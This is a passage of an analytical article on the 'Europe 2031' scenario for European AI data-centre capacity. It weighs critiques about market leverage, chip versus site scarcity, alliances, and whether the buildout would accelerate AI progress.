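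Von Thun would rather use access to the European market as leverage. He cites a calculation that AI companies limited to the United States would need an average of $2,400 a month from each of 70 million white-collar workers, or about $2 trillion a year. Juijn replies, according to Science|Business, that American companies will have little reason to keep serving Europe if compute becomes very scarce. A shortfall would support Europe 2031 on this point, because companies with plenty of chips would need European customers, but companies with too few could sell more of their capacity at home.

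Kaltheuner also points out that Europe 2031 proposes that Europe ally with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea while competing with them for chips. These aims conflict only if chips, or equipment that every country needs, are scarce. Even then, the conflict might be small. If Europe's extra 35 GW came proportionally from the United States and other countries outside China, those other countries would lose about 5 GW.

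In *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* (Effective Altruism Forum, 2026), Sarah Weiler argues that the Europe 2031 scenario hides contestable assumptions inside a story. One is that data centres would protect Europe from coercion even though the leading AI companies would still be American. Another is that building them would not speed up AI development, or that faster development is not a risk worth fighting.

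If chips are scarce, European data centres would not add to the world's compute, so they would probably have little effect on the speed of AI development. If sites are scarce, an increase from 280 to 315 GW would bring AI progress forward by about three weeks at recent growth rates. This effect is small, but it means the assumption of fixed chip supply also matters for safety.

Europe 2031's *About* (2026) says that the story is not a prediction and that it focuses on sovereignty because Europe needs power of its own to reduce AI's risks. A commenter on Weiler's post compared the scenario to a fire alarm, which does not have to be as thorough as a fire-safety report. Weiler replied that ill-considered action can be worse than none. The fire-alarm defence works for the story, but not for the 15% target, which commits governments to particular amounts of land, power and money.
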